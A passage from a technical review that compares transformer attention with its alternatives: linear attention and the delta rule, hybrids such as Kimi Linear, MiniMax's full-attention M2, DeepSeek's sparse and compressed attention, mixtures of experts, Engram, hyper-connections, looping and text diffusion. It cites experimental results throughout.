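States can also be much larger than this. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) counts *d*² + *d* numbers per head in a linear attention layer. With 32 heads, *d* = 128 and 16-bit numbers, one layer holds about 8.5 million bits, in theory enough for 540,000 random tokens. A full-attention layer of the same shape, with separate keys and values for every head, stores 131,072 bits per token, so its KV cache passes 8.5 million bits after 65 tokens. The copying argument proves that memory must grow with the length of a random text, but only by 15.6 bits per token. The KV cache is thousands of times larger than copying requires,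 though it also helps with other tasks.

### Copying and recall in experiments

Trained models fail long before their states are full. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer. A transformer with a position encoding designed for copying stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters.

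They also tested already trained language models on a made-up phone book. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters looked up numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of their size. The order of the information also matters. In another test, where the models were told what to look for before reading the string, Mamba did as well as the best transformer because it could ignore everything else.

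*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) measured how much this weakness matters in ordinary text. It compared transformers with gated convolutions, which combine tokens through learned filters that are the same for every text. In the test text, 82 percent of the performance gap came from the 6.4 percent of tokens that complete a word pair seen earlier in the text but rare in training, such as a first name and surname. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a convolutional model with 1.4 billion.

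In a synthetic test with several lookups per text, attention models with a width of 64 solved the task at every length up to 512 tokens. The convolutional models had to be at least as wide as the text was long to get more than 90 percent right. But on real text, a small amount of attention closed most of the gap between the two kinds of model. Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a convolutional model of about 350 million parameters, and each layer selected 256 tokens per text to apply attention to. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, fell from 11.01 to 9.59, compared with 9.44 for a comparable transformer.

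Exact recall also takes far less than quadratic time on an ordinary computer. As Arora and colleagues point out, a program can keep a sorted index of earlier tokens and look up each new one, which takes about *n* log *n* steps. This avoids comparing every pair of tokens, although recall still needs a memory that grows with the text.

The models in both papers date from 2023 or earlier. The copying bound also applies to all later models with a fixed-size state, but the measured gaps may be smaller for those with larger states or better update rules.

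### What transformers can't compute in one pass

Suppose a text describes a long series of swaps among five cups and asks where each cup ends up. A person would keep the current arrangement in mind and update it after every swap. A transformer has no such running state. It has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that this limits what a transformer can compute before it writes anything. If the number of bits in each intermediate value grows only with log *n*, the transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve with threshold gates, which check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than any practical model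 uses.

The cup problem is probably outside TC⁰. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits can become deeper as the input gets longer. Most complexity theorists believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through swap sequences of every length in one pass.

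A recurrent layer can do this with very little memory. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a state of *n* − 1 numbers is enough to track *n* objects, so four numbers are enough for five cups. Each swap multiplies the state by a different matrix, so the layer's matrix must depend on the current token. In many recurrent designs it doesn't. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) added such a matrix to a linear state-space model, and a single layer then learned to track permutations.

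Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues instead that some more powerful models are almost as parallel in practice. In linear recurrent layers, for example, the updates are matrix multiplications. A computer can combine these in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so a million updates take only about 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the length of the text, but so slowly that it adds little time.

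The same arithmetic weakens the case against transformers. Alman and Yu cite a proof that transformers can track any finite state if their depth grows with log *n*. Large models already have dozens of layers, so in principle they could follow five cups through very long texts. This doesn't show that training would find such a solution.

Transformers can also avoid the limit by writing down intermediate results, because Merrill and Sabharwal's proof doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer writing T intermediate tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. A transformer can solve the cup problem by writing the new arrangement after each swap. With no limit on how many tokens they write, transformers can simulate any computer program, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*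 (2026) explains.

A transformer can solve problems like tracking a long series of swaps by writing out its reasoning, but this takes extra time and computation. For 10,000 swaps, it has to write at least 10,000 extra tokens one after another and reread a growing cache for each. A suitable recurrent layer has the answer as soon as it has read the text.

### Hybrids and sparse attention

Attention is good at recall and recurrence is good at tracking state, so a model with both should be able to do more than a model with only one. *Olmo Hybrid* proves that some tasks are possible for hybrids but not for pure transformers or pure linear recurrent networks. One such task might be to read a long phone book, follow a long shuffle of five names from it, and give the number of whoever ends up first. A recurrent network runs out of memory for the phone book, and a transformer can't follow a long enough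 shuffle in one pass. A hybrid can track the names with its recurrent layers and look up the number with attention.

This makes it hard to argue from theory that the pure transformer is optimal, because replacing some of its attention layers can both save computation and add abilities. However, the proof covers only what a hybrid can represent, not what it will learn from ordinary text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) uses the theory to predict that attention should help most where a model has to repeat earlier text or close a bracket, and that recurrence should help most where the next token depends on a changing state.

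Sparse attention also saves computation, by having each token attend to only a few earlier ones. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) describes recent hybrids whose recurrent layers read a fixed number of the highest-scoring entries in the KV cache. Haverbeck and colleagues prove that finding these entries without checking all of them is also hard in the worst case. Even if a single key is certain to receive, say, half of the attention, no method can always find it in substantially fewer than *n* steps, assuming SETH and allowing any polynomial amount of preparation.

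Actual text may be much easier. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (2026) counted the keys needed to cover a given share of the attention in several language models as they processed long works of fiction. The number grew more slowly than the length of the text, as a power of that length with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, a text 100 times as long would need only 10 times as many keys. A text of random tokens, with questions about arbitrary places in it, would still require full quadratic attention, but few people need a language model to process such text.

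## How do replacements for attention perform in practice?

Developers reduce the memory and time that attention needs on long texts in two main ways. Some replace most attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size memory. Others keep the KV cache but let each token read only part of it. Both methods achieve large savings, but there is much less evidence that they lower the loss for a given amount of training compute.

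### Linear attention as a running sum

Linear attention drops the exponential from the softmax and uses each token's score, q·k, directly as its weight. The output is then the sum of (q·k)v over all tokens so far, where q is the current query and k and v are a token's key and value. As in Alman and Song's fast algorithm, the query can wait until the end. The layer only has to store a running sum of key-value products, called its state S, and update it for each new token:

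S ← S + kvᵀ

Here kvᵀ is a table with a row for each number in the key and a column for each number in the value, and each cell contains the product of the two. To look something up, the layer multiplies each row of S by the matching number in the query and adds up the rows, which gives Sᵀq.

The drawback is that entries mix. Suppose Anna is in room 10 and Ben is in room 20, and Anna then moves to room 30. Anna's key is (1, 0), Ben's is (0.6, 0.8), and the value is the room number, so the state has two numbers. A lookup with Anna's key returns the first. Anna's first room makes the state (10, 0). Ben's room adds 20 × (0.6, 0.8), or (12, 16), and Anna's move adds (30, 0), which makes the state (52, 16). The layer therefore returns 52 for Anna, which is her old room plus her new room plus 0.6 times Ben's. Some versions divide by the total weight, here 2.6, and return 20 instead of the correct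 answer, 30.

### The delta rule

The delta rule fixes this by looking up the old value before storing the new one. The layer then adds only the difference between the two:

S ← S + βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

The term Sᵀk is the value currently stored under the key. The network computes β for each token, usually between 0 and 1, to set how much of the difference to add. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) describes this as erasing the old value and writing a new one. With β = 1, the two rules give these results for Anna and Ben:

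| Latest fact | State, plain sum | Anna's room, plain sum | State, delta rule | Anna's room, delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is in 10 | (10, 0) | 10 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Ben is in 20 | (22, 16) | 22 | (18.4, 11.2) | 18.4 |
| Anna moves to 30 | (52, 16) | 52 | (30, 11.2) | 30 |

The delta rule gets Anna's new room exactly right, but it doesn't prevent all mixing. A lookup for Ben now returns 0.6 × 30 + 0.8 × 11.2, or about 27, because his key overlaps with Anna's. Two keys don't interfere if their dot product is zero, but if each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can all have dot products of zero with one another.

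### Gating and Mamba-2

The delta rule corrects only what is stored under the current key, so outdated entries under other keys stay in the state. Gating removes them by multiplying the whole state by a factor between 0 and 1 before each update. With a constant factor of 0.99, an entry falls to 37 percent of its original size after 100 tokens and to less than 1 percent after 500. In most designs the network computes the factor from the current token, so it can learn to keep the state for a while and then clear it quickly.

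Mamba-2 is a state-space model, but its update is the same as linear attention with gating and no delta rule. Lightning Attention, which the Chinese company MiniMax used in an earlier model, has an even simpler update, in which each head has a fixed factor that doesn't depend on the text (*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, 2026).

Gated DeltaNet combines gating with the delta rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) in *Kimi Linear* (2025). KDA gives each row of the state its own factor, so a layer can forget some things faster than others. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) point out in *Gated DeltaNet-2* that β still controls both how much to erase and how much to write. Their layer, GDN2, replaces β with an erase gate b, which has one number for each entry of the key, and a write gate w,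 which has one for each entry of the value.

| Layer | How the old state shrinks | What the layer then adds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | not at all | kvᵀ |
| Lightning Attention | by a fixed factor | kvᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | by a factor that depends on the token | kvᵀ |
| DeltaNet | not at all | βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | by a factor that depends on the token | βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ |
| KDA | by a separate factor for each row | βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ |
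| GDN2 | by a separate factor for each row | k(w⊙v − Sᵀ(b⊙k))ᵀ |

In the last column, S is the state after shrinking, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The delta rule seems hard to run in parallel, because each update depends on the state left by the previous token. According to *Gated Delta Networks*, the DeltaNet layer got little attention for this reason until researchers found a faster training method in 2024. The method splits the text into chunks and rewrites all the updates within a chunk as a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. Only the state at the end of each chunk passes to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, for example, a text of 4,096 tokens takes 64 sequential steps instead of 4,096. This is an example of the hardware lottery, because DeltaNet became popular only after researchers made it train efficiently on GPUs.

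### Tests at equal size

Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with these layers on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Every model had the same training recipe, and the recurrent layers had states of equal size. The hybrid version alternates GDN2 layers with attention layers that have a window of about 2,000 tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy, nine general tests | Average accuracy, six recall tests |
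|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.22 | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 16.79 | 51.8% | 26.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.40 | 52.1% | 28.1% |
| KDA | 16.81 | 52.3% | 28.7% |
| GDN2 | 15.90 | 53.1% | 29.9% |
| GDN2 with windowed attention | 15.62 | 54.0% | 42.3% |

Better update rules help, and the recurrent models beat the transformer on general tests. But all the recurrent models are far worse at recall. On FDA, which requires extracting facts from documents, GDN2 scored 20 percent and the transformer scored 55 percent.

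The transformer in this comparison was probably a weak one. In the easiest retrieval test, which requires finding one item hidden in filler text, it scored 100 percent at 2,000 tokens but only 51 percent at 4,000, the length it was trained on. A transformer with full attention can normally find the item at its training length. All models also shared one set of optimizer settings, which may have suited some designs better than others. A perplexity 17 percent below the transformer's is therefore weak evidence that recurrent layers learn so much more from the same data.

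The hybrid scored high on recall because Hatamizadeh and colleagues cut the texts in those tests to about 2,000 tokens, the length of its attention window, so its attention covered the whole text. But in the easiest retrieval test, the hybrid found the hidden item in only 55 percent of 4,000-token texts and 27 percent of 8,000-token texts. These rates are close to the share of the text that the window covers, which is half and a quarter. GDN2 without attention scored 100 and 98 percent. The hybrid seems to have learned to rely on the window for retrieval, even though its recurrent layers could have done better.

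Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tested the effect of the delta rule by training a version of GDN2 that keeps both gates but simply adds new values to the state. WikiText perplexity rose only from 15.90 to 16.28. In a harder retrieval test, where the hidden item is a long random string, accuracy at 2,000 tokens fell from 89.8 to 72.1 percent. The delta rule therefore matters more for retrieval than for average prediction, as the example of Anna's room suggests.

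The recurrent layers ranked in the same order in a larger test. The models had 31.6 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3.2 billion, and included a few full-attention layers. After training on 300 billion tokens, the GDN2 model averaged 62.7 percent, compared with 61.3 for KDA and 60.1 for Mamba-2. But the test did not include a pure transformer. GDN2 may soon lose its lead, since *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents found a layer that beats it at 1.3 billion parameters.

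### Why a few full-attention layers are enough

A hybrid relies on full attention for exact lookups, but it needs a complete cache only in enough layers to do them. When one layer looks up a name or number and adds it to the current token's vector, the residual connection makes it available to all later layers.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often that is. They trained small models with the same compute and different proportions of KDA to full attention:

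| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

A ratio of three to one gave the lowest perplexity and cut the KV cache to a quarter of its size. Even a ratio of seven to one did better than full attention alone. The improvement of about 2 percent is much smaller than the 17 percent in NVIDIA's test, which is another reason to doubt the transformer used in that test.

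Zhang and colleagues then trained three larger models on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Each had 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active per token. One used only full attention with compressed keys and values, like DeepSeek-V3, and the other two were three-to-one hybrids. These are scores from *Kimi Linear*:

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear (KDA hybrid) |
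|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER (mostly retrieval, 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Frames (combining several sources) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of all long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear did at least as well as full attention on most tests, and the shared recipe makes this comparison more convincing than most. But full attention won on two long-text tests, Frames and LongBench v2, and tied on MATH, so the abstract's claim of a sizeable lead "across all evaluated tasks" is too strong. The ordinary Gated DeltaNet hybrid also had a lower long-text average than full attention, so hybrids don't automatically match it on long texts.

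### How much compute does a hybrid save?

Zhang and colleagues also trained five sizes of each design, with 0.65 to 1.7 billion active parameters, and fitted a scaling law to the losses. Kimi Linear reached the same loss with about 14 percent less training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16.

This gain may not last at larger scales. The fitted scaling exponent is 0.0536 for full attention and 0.0527 for Kimi Linear, so the curves slowly converge. On these curves, the gain is about 1.18 for the smallest models in the experiment and 1.14 for the largest, and it disappears at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and a tiny error in either exponent would move the crossing point a long way or remove it. Zhang and colleagues also tuned the settings for full attention and reused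 them for Kimi Linear, and they expect Kimi Linear to improve with its own tuning. The safest conclusion is that the gain was small in the experiment and is unknown at the scale of the largest models.

The savings are much larger on long texts. Kimi Linear takes 1.84 milliseconds to generate each token when the document is a million tokens long, compared with 11.48 for full attention. Much of that sixfold speedup comes from the smaller cache, which leaves room for more users in a batch. With one user, generation is at most 2.2 times as fast. Kimi Linear reads a million-token text 2.9 times as fast as full attention, but the two designs take about the same time to read 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

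This pattern arises because attention takes a larger share of the computation as the context gets longer. In a transformer layer with a width of 4,096 and a two-matrix MLP, computing the attention scores and weighted averages takes 14 percent of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 98 percent at a million. If linear attention replaced these steps in three out of four layers and required no computation itself, it would save 11 percent of the total at 4,096 tokens and 73 percent at a million.

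Developers can also convert a trained transformer. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) replaces three of every four attention layers in existing models with Gated DeltaNet layers. At 128,000 tokens, the cache and recurrent states together take about a quarter as much memory as the original model's cache.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

On October 30, 2025, the day *Kimi Linear* came out, MiniMax explained why it had given up on hybrids like its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, which mixed Lightning Attention with full attention. Its new model, M2, has 229.9 billion parameters and uses full attention in all 62 layers, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

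The main reason was quality. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, wrote in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrids had looked just as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several pieces of information. His team developed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But they didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses.

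Having too few full-attention layers could cause such a weakness. For example, to find the phone number of Anna's manager, a model must first look up who the manager is, then look up that person's number. Each lookup has to happen in a later layer than the one before, so a model with few full-attention layers can do fewer lookups before it writes a token. MiniMax didn't offer this explanation, but it fits Kimi Linear's lower score on Frames.

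Sun also thought the software wasn't ready. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but in practice memory traffic limited many linear designs, even in training. They were also more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and developers still had to work out how to reuse stored conversations and how to check several guessed tokens at once. He expected all of these problems to be solvable.

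MiniMax also tried sliding windows, where a token attends only to recent tokens. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the team continued training existing models with various mixtures of windowed and full attention, in some cases for trillions of tokens. Sun reports that performance dropped noticeably as texts got longer. He says this happened because particular attention heads learn early in training to find information far back in the text, and later training can hardly move this ability elsewhere.

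By contrast, Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, reports in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that a mixture of windowed and full attention matches or beats full attention alone. It credits an attention sink, a learned number in the softmax that lets a head give almost no weight to any token. Sun writes that his team's problem had nothing to do with sinks. If his explanation is right, it mattered more that MiniMax changed its models after they had learned to rely on full attention.

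MiniMax's experience is good evidence that standard tests can miss a hybrid's weaknesses. It is weaker evidence against current hybrids, because Lightning Attention lacks both the delta rule and a factor that depends on the text. In Moonshot AI's synthetic tests of copying, recall and state tracking, KDA did best, while Mamba-2, which also lacks the delta rule, failed all three. But Kimi Linear has only a fifth of M2's parameters, so its results don't rule out a problem that appears at larger scale.

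### Sparse attention

A model with sparse attention has to choose which parts of the cache to read for each token. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small extra network called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a relevance score. To score a token, it compares a few short query vectors with that token's short key, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest with learned weights. The model then applies ordinary attention to the highest-scoring tokens only.

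The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, so its total compute grows with the square of the text length, but each comparison takes much less compute than in full attention. This design therefore doesn't need to get around the lower bounds for attention. DeepSeek added it to an existing model through further training and changed nothing else in the architecture. This conversion may be easier than MiniMax's switch to sliding windows, because any token can still be selected, so heads that search far back in the text can keep working.

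*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also compresses the cache, in two ways. In some layers, each small block of tokens becomes one entry, a weighted average with learned weights, and the indexer selects which entries to attend to. In other layers, each much larger block becomes one entry, and the model attends to all of them. Every layer also attends to the most recent tokens uncompressed, since a token can't attend to a compressed block until that block is complete.

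*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that V4-Flash, the smaller version, has 21 layers in which each token attends to up to 512 selected entries, and 20 in which each entry covers 128 tokens. In a text of a million tokens, a token in one of those 20 layers would attend to about 7,800 compressed entries, compared with a million under full attention. If each entry in the other 21 layers covered four tokens, the indexer would still have to score 250,000 entries to select the 512.

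At a million tokens, V4-Pro, the larger version, needs 27 percent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 percent of its cache. V4-Flash needs 10 percent of the computation and 7 percent of the cache. Compression and selection account for only part of these savings. Storing most of the cache in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers nearly halves its size, and V4-Flash also needs less computation because it has only 13 billion active parameters. DeepSeek also reports that V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most tests before fine-tuning, but the two models differ in optimizer, residual connections and training data as well as attention. The result therefore shows that strong models can use compressed attention, but not whether compressing attention changed the loss.

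MiniMax compared sparse and full attention more directly. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a design in which each group of query heads selects a few blocks of the cache. In a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters, it matched full attention on most tests and needed 28.4 times less attention computation per token at a million tokens, but it did worse at retrieval from long texts. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes the change as a move from M2's full attention to the M3 series. MiniMax went back to attention that needs less computation within a year, but the new design keeps a cache instead of a fixed-size memory.

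### What open models use

The table lists open-weight models released between October 2025 and September 2026. The V4.1-Flash entry comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The Nemotron-3 Nano entry follows the description by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who built their larger test models in that model's style.

| Model | Developer | Attention design | Cache that grows with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
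| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | three KDA layers per full-attention layer | a quarter of the layers |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | 48 linear-attention and 16 full-attention layers | a quarter of the layers |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | NVIDIA | recurrent layers and a few full-attention layers | only the full-attention layers |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | sliding windows and full attention | only the full-attention layers |
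| MiniMax-M2 | MiniMax | full attention in all 62 layers | every layer |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | selected entries in 21 layers, heavy compression in 20 | compressed |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | sliding windows in 2 layers, compressed sparse attention in 38 | compressed |

Only one of these seven models uses full attention throughout, and its developer has since designed a more efficient replacement. But all seven still use softmax attention and keep some record of the whole text that grows with its length, so none relies on a fixed-size memory alone. They also keep the MLPs or mixtures of experts and the residual connections, and DeepSeek still calls V4 a transformer.

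These seven models come from six developers, most of them Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the attention designs of their strongest models, so outsiders don't know whether the best systems use hybrids, sparse attention or something unpublished.

Developers' choices are good evidence about what long texts cost to process. AI agents can work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a company that serves them would accept a design with the same or even slightly worse loss if it made each token several times cheaper. The popularity of hybrids and sparse attention therefore suggests that they do little harm, but not that they learn more from the same compute. The best measurement of whether they do is still Kimi Linear's gain of 1.16, in models with fewer than 2 billion active parameters. Sun made the same distinction when he defended M2. He wrote that a developer who wanted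 to reach the same quality with fewer training tokens would probably bet on something other than efficient attention, because "the race for efficient attention is a race to save compute".

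## What is gained by changing the other parts of the transformer?

Mixtures of experts, which change the MLP layers, have achieved a much larger compute-equivalent gain than Kimi Linear's 1.16. More recent designs change the residual connections, add a memory for common phrases or run the same layers several times. These designs have smaller gains, and some need more compute than an ordinary transformer.

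### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts (MoE) layer contains parallel MLPs, called experts. A small matrix called the router turns each token's vector into one score per expert. The token goes only to the experts with the highest scores, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for each token.

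In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared this design with a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. They trained each model on the same 262 billion tokens. MoE-27B has 72 experts and sends each token to six of them, plus two that process every token. Engram-27B also has a lookup memory.

| | Dense-4B | MoE-27B | Engram-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
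| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion |
| Active parameters | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Validation loss | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 |

MoE-27B's loss is 0.134 lower than the dense model's for the same training compute. To close this gap, a dense model would need about four times the compute according to the scaling exponent that *Kimi Linear* gives for full attention, or about eight times according to the Chinchilla formula. The gain is probably equivalent to several times the compute, but the test doesn't support a more exact figure because both fits come from other data.

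*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fitted a scaling law to this gain. The gain depends mainly on the ratio of total to active parameters, raised to a power that grows with the compute budget. For example, if one parameter in 16 is active, an increase in the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the gain from 4 to 5.3. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when adding experts mainly changes the constants of a scaling law and not its exponents, in which case the gain would instead stay about the same at every scale. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) considers five factors, including the number of active experts, and finds that their effects often depend on one another and that increasing a factor doesn't always help.

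MoE-27B needs more memory than the dense model because it has to store 6.5 times as many parameters. A dense model with 26.7 billion parameters would fit in the same memory and would probably predict text better, but it would take about seven times as much compute per token. Developers with plenty of memory therefore gain more from experts than people who run models on laptops.

### A lookup memory for common phrases

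Transformers spend some of their computation on recognizing fixed phrases. Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University cite an analysis of how a language model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". After two layers, the vector for the last token represents only the country, and it takes about six layers to represent the person. A table could supply this information in one step.

Their module, Engram, takes the last two and the last three tokens and looks up a stored vector for each combination. A table with a row for every combination of three tokens would need about a quadrillion rows, so Engram uses hash functions to assign each combination to a row in a much smaller table. Different combinations sometimes share a row. To reduce the effect of these collisions, Engram looks up each combination with eight hash functions and joins the results. A gate then compares the retrieved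 vector with the token's current vector, which already contains information from earlier text, and shrinks the retrieved vector to almost zero if the two don't fit.

Engram-27B has 55 experts instead of MoE-27B's 72 and uses the freed parameters for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. In smaller tests, the loss was lowest when the table held 20 to 25 percent of the inactive parameters. When it held about 60 percent, the model was no better than a pure mixture of experts.

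Cheng and colleagues report that Engram-27B reached MoE-27B's final loss after 46,000 of 50,000 training steps, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.09. This estimate may be too low, because loss often falls quickly as the learning rate drops near the end of training. A run planned for 46,000 steps would have completed that drop and probably reached a lower loss. Converting the difference in loss to compute gives a gain of 1.15 with *Kimi Linear*'s exponent and 1.25 with the Chinchilla formula. Test scores improved more than these gains would suggest. At equal loss, Engram-27B also found 97 percent of the items in a test of retrieving several items at once from a long text, compared with 84 percent for MoE-27B.

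The table also suits current hardware. The text alone determines which row the model needs, so the software can fetch that row from the computer's ordinary memory while the chip works on earlier layers. A table of 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3 percent.

### Wider residual connections

Instead of a single residual vector per token, hyper-connections keep several, usually four, called streams. A layer's input is a weighted sum of the streams, so the layer itself is no wider than before. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) writes the update as

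X ← HX + hoᵀ

where X holds the streams as rows, o is the layer's output, h sets how much of it each stream receives, and H is a small matrix that mixes the streams. The network computes these weights partly from the current token. They need little arithmetic because there are only four streams, but the chip has to move several times as much data for the residual connections.

The mixing can make training unstable. If H increased the signal by 14 percent at each of 60 mixing steps, the signal would grow about 2,600-fold. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured increases of up to about 3,000-fold in a model with 27 billion parameters, and its loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps.

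They solve this by requiring every entry of H to be at least zero and every row and column to add up to 1. For example, if two streams hold 10 and 20, the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) mixes them into 13 and 17, which still add up to 30. Multiplying such matrices together gives another matrix of the same kind, so the signal can't grow from layer to layer. To get such a matrix, the software makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is approximate, but it reduced the largest increase to about 1.6-fold.

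Xie and colleagues, also at DeepSeek, tested this version, mHC, against the same 27-billion-parameter mixture of experts with ordinary residual connections. mHC lowered the loss by 0.021 and raised the BBH score from 43.8 to 51.0. If the baseline's loss was close to MoE-27B's, the two conversions give compute-equivalent gains of about 1.3 and 1.5. Each training step took 6.7 percent longer. The advantage shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters.

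DeepSeek has since used mHC in DeepSeek-V4, according to *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026). This shows that mHC is practical at large scale, but V4 has too many other changes to measure how much mHC helped.

### Running the same layers several times

Looped transformers, of which the Universal Transformer is an early example, pass each token through the same block of layers repeatedly. This reduces the number of parameters but not the amount of computation.

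Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models to measure what each pass contributes. Every model applies 20 layers to each token. The first two and last two layers run once, and the other 16 are either separate layers or a smaller block that runs two, four or eight times. In the Chinchilla formula, the researchers replaced the number of parameters N with

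N(once) + rᵠ × N(looped)

where r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, a looped block would be as good as r separate blocks. If φ were 0, the extra passes would add nothing. The fit gave 0.46, so four passes make the looped parameters worth about 1.9 times their number, at four times the arithmetic.

A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes therefore does as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. This is a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.6, so looping makes training less efficient. The gap in loss between looped and ordinary models didn't close in a run with about 20 times the compute of the largest models in the fit. Hyper-connections between passes narrowed the gap by raising φ to 0.65.

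Looping can still make sense when memory is scarce. *Parcae* (2026) kept both parameter count and training compute fixed, and found that the best number of passes grows with the compute budget. Schwethelm and colleagues also cite tests at equal compute in which looped models do worse on factual knowledge but match or beat ordinary models at reasoning. Average loss may therefore understate how well looped models do on some tasks.

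### Text diffusion

Text diffusion usually keeps the transformer's layers but changes what they learn to predict. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens, and the network predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones. To generate text, the model starts with hidden tokens and fills in the ones it is most confident about. It can fill in several per step, so the chip does more computation each time it reads the parameters. Open diffusion models generate about 2.5 times as many tokens per second as ordinary models of similar accuracy.

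An earlier study estimated that diffusion language models need 16 times as much training compute as ordinary transformers to reach the same loss. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked this estimate with about 1,700 models. The earlier study scored diffusion models by an upper limit on their loss, averaged over random orders of filling in tokens. Wang and colleagues computed the exact loss for the order the model would actually use. They also tested block diffusion, which writes blocks of tokens from left to right, using diffusion only within each block. The best block models have one part that reads the finished text and another that fills in the current block.

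| Model | Training compute relative to an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|
| Diffusion over the whole text, old scoring | 17.8 times |
| Diffusion over the whole text, exact loss | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, two-part network | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, two-part network | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, two-part network | 3.0 times |

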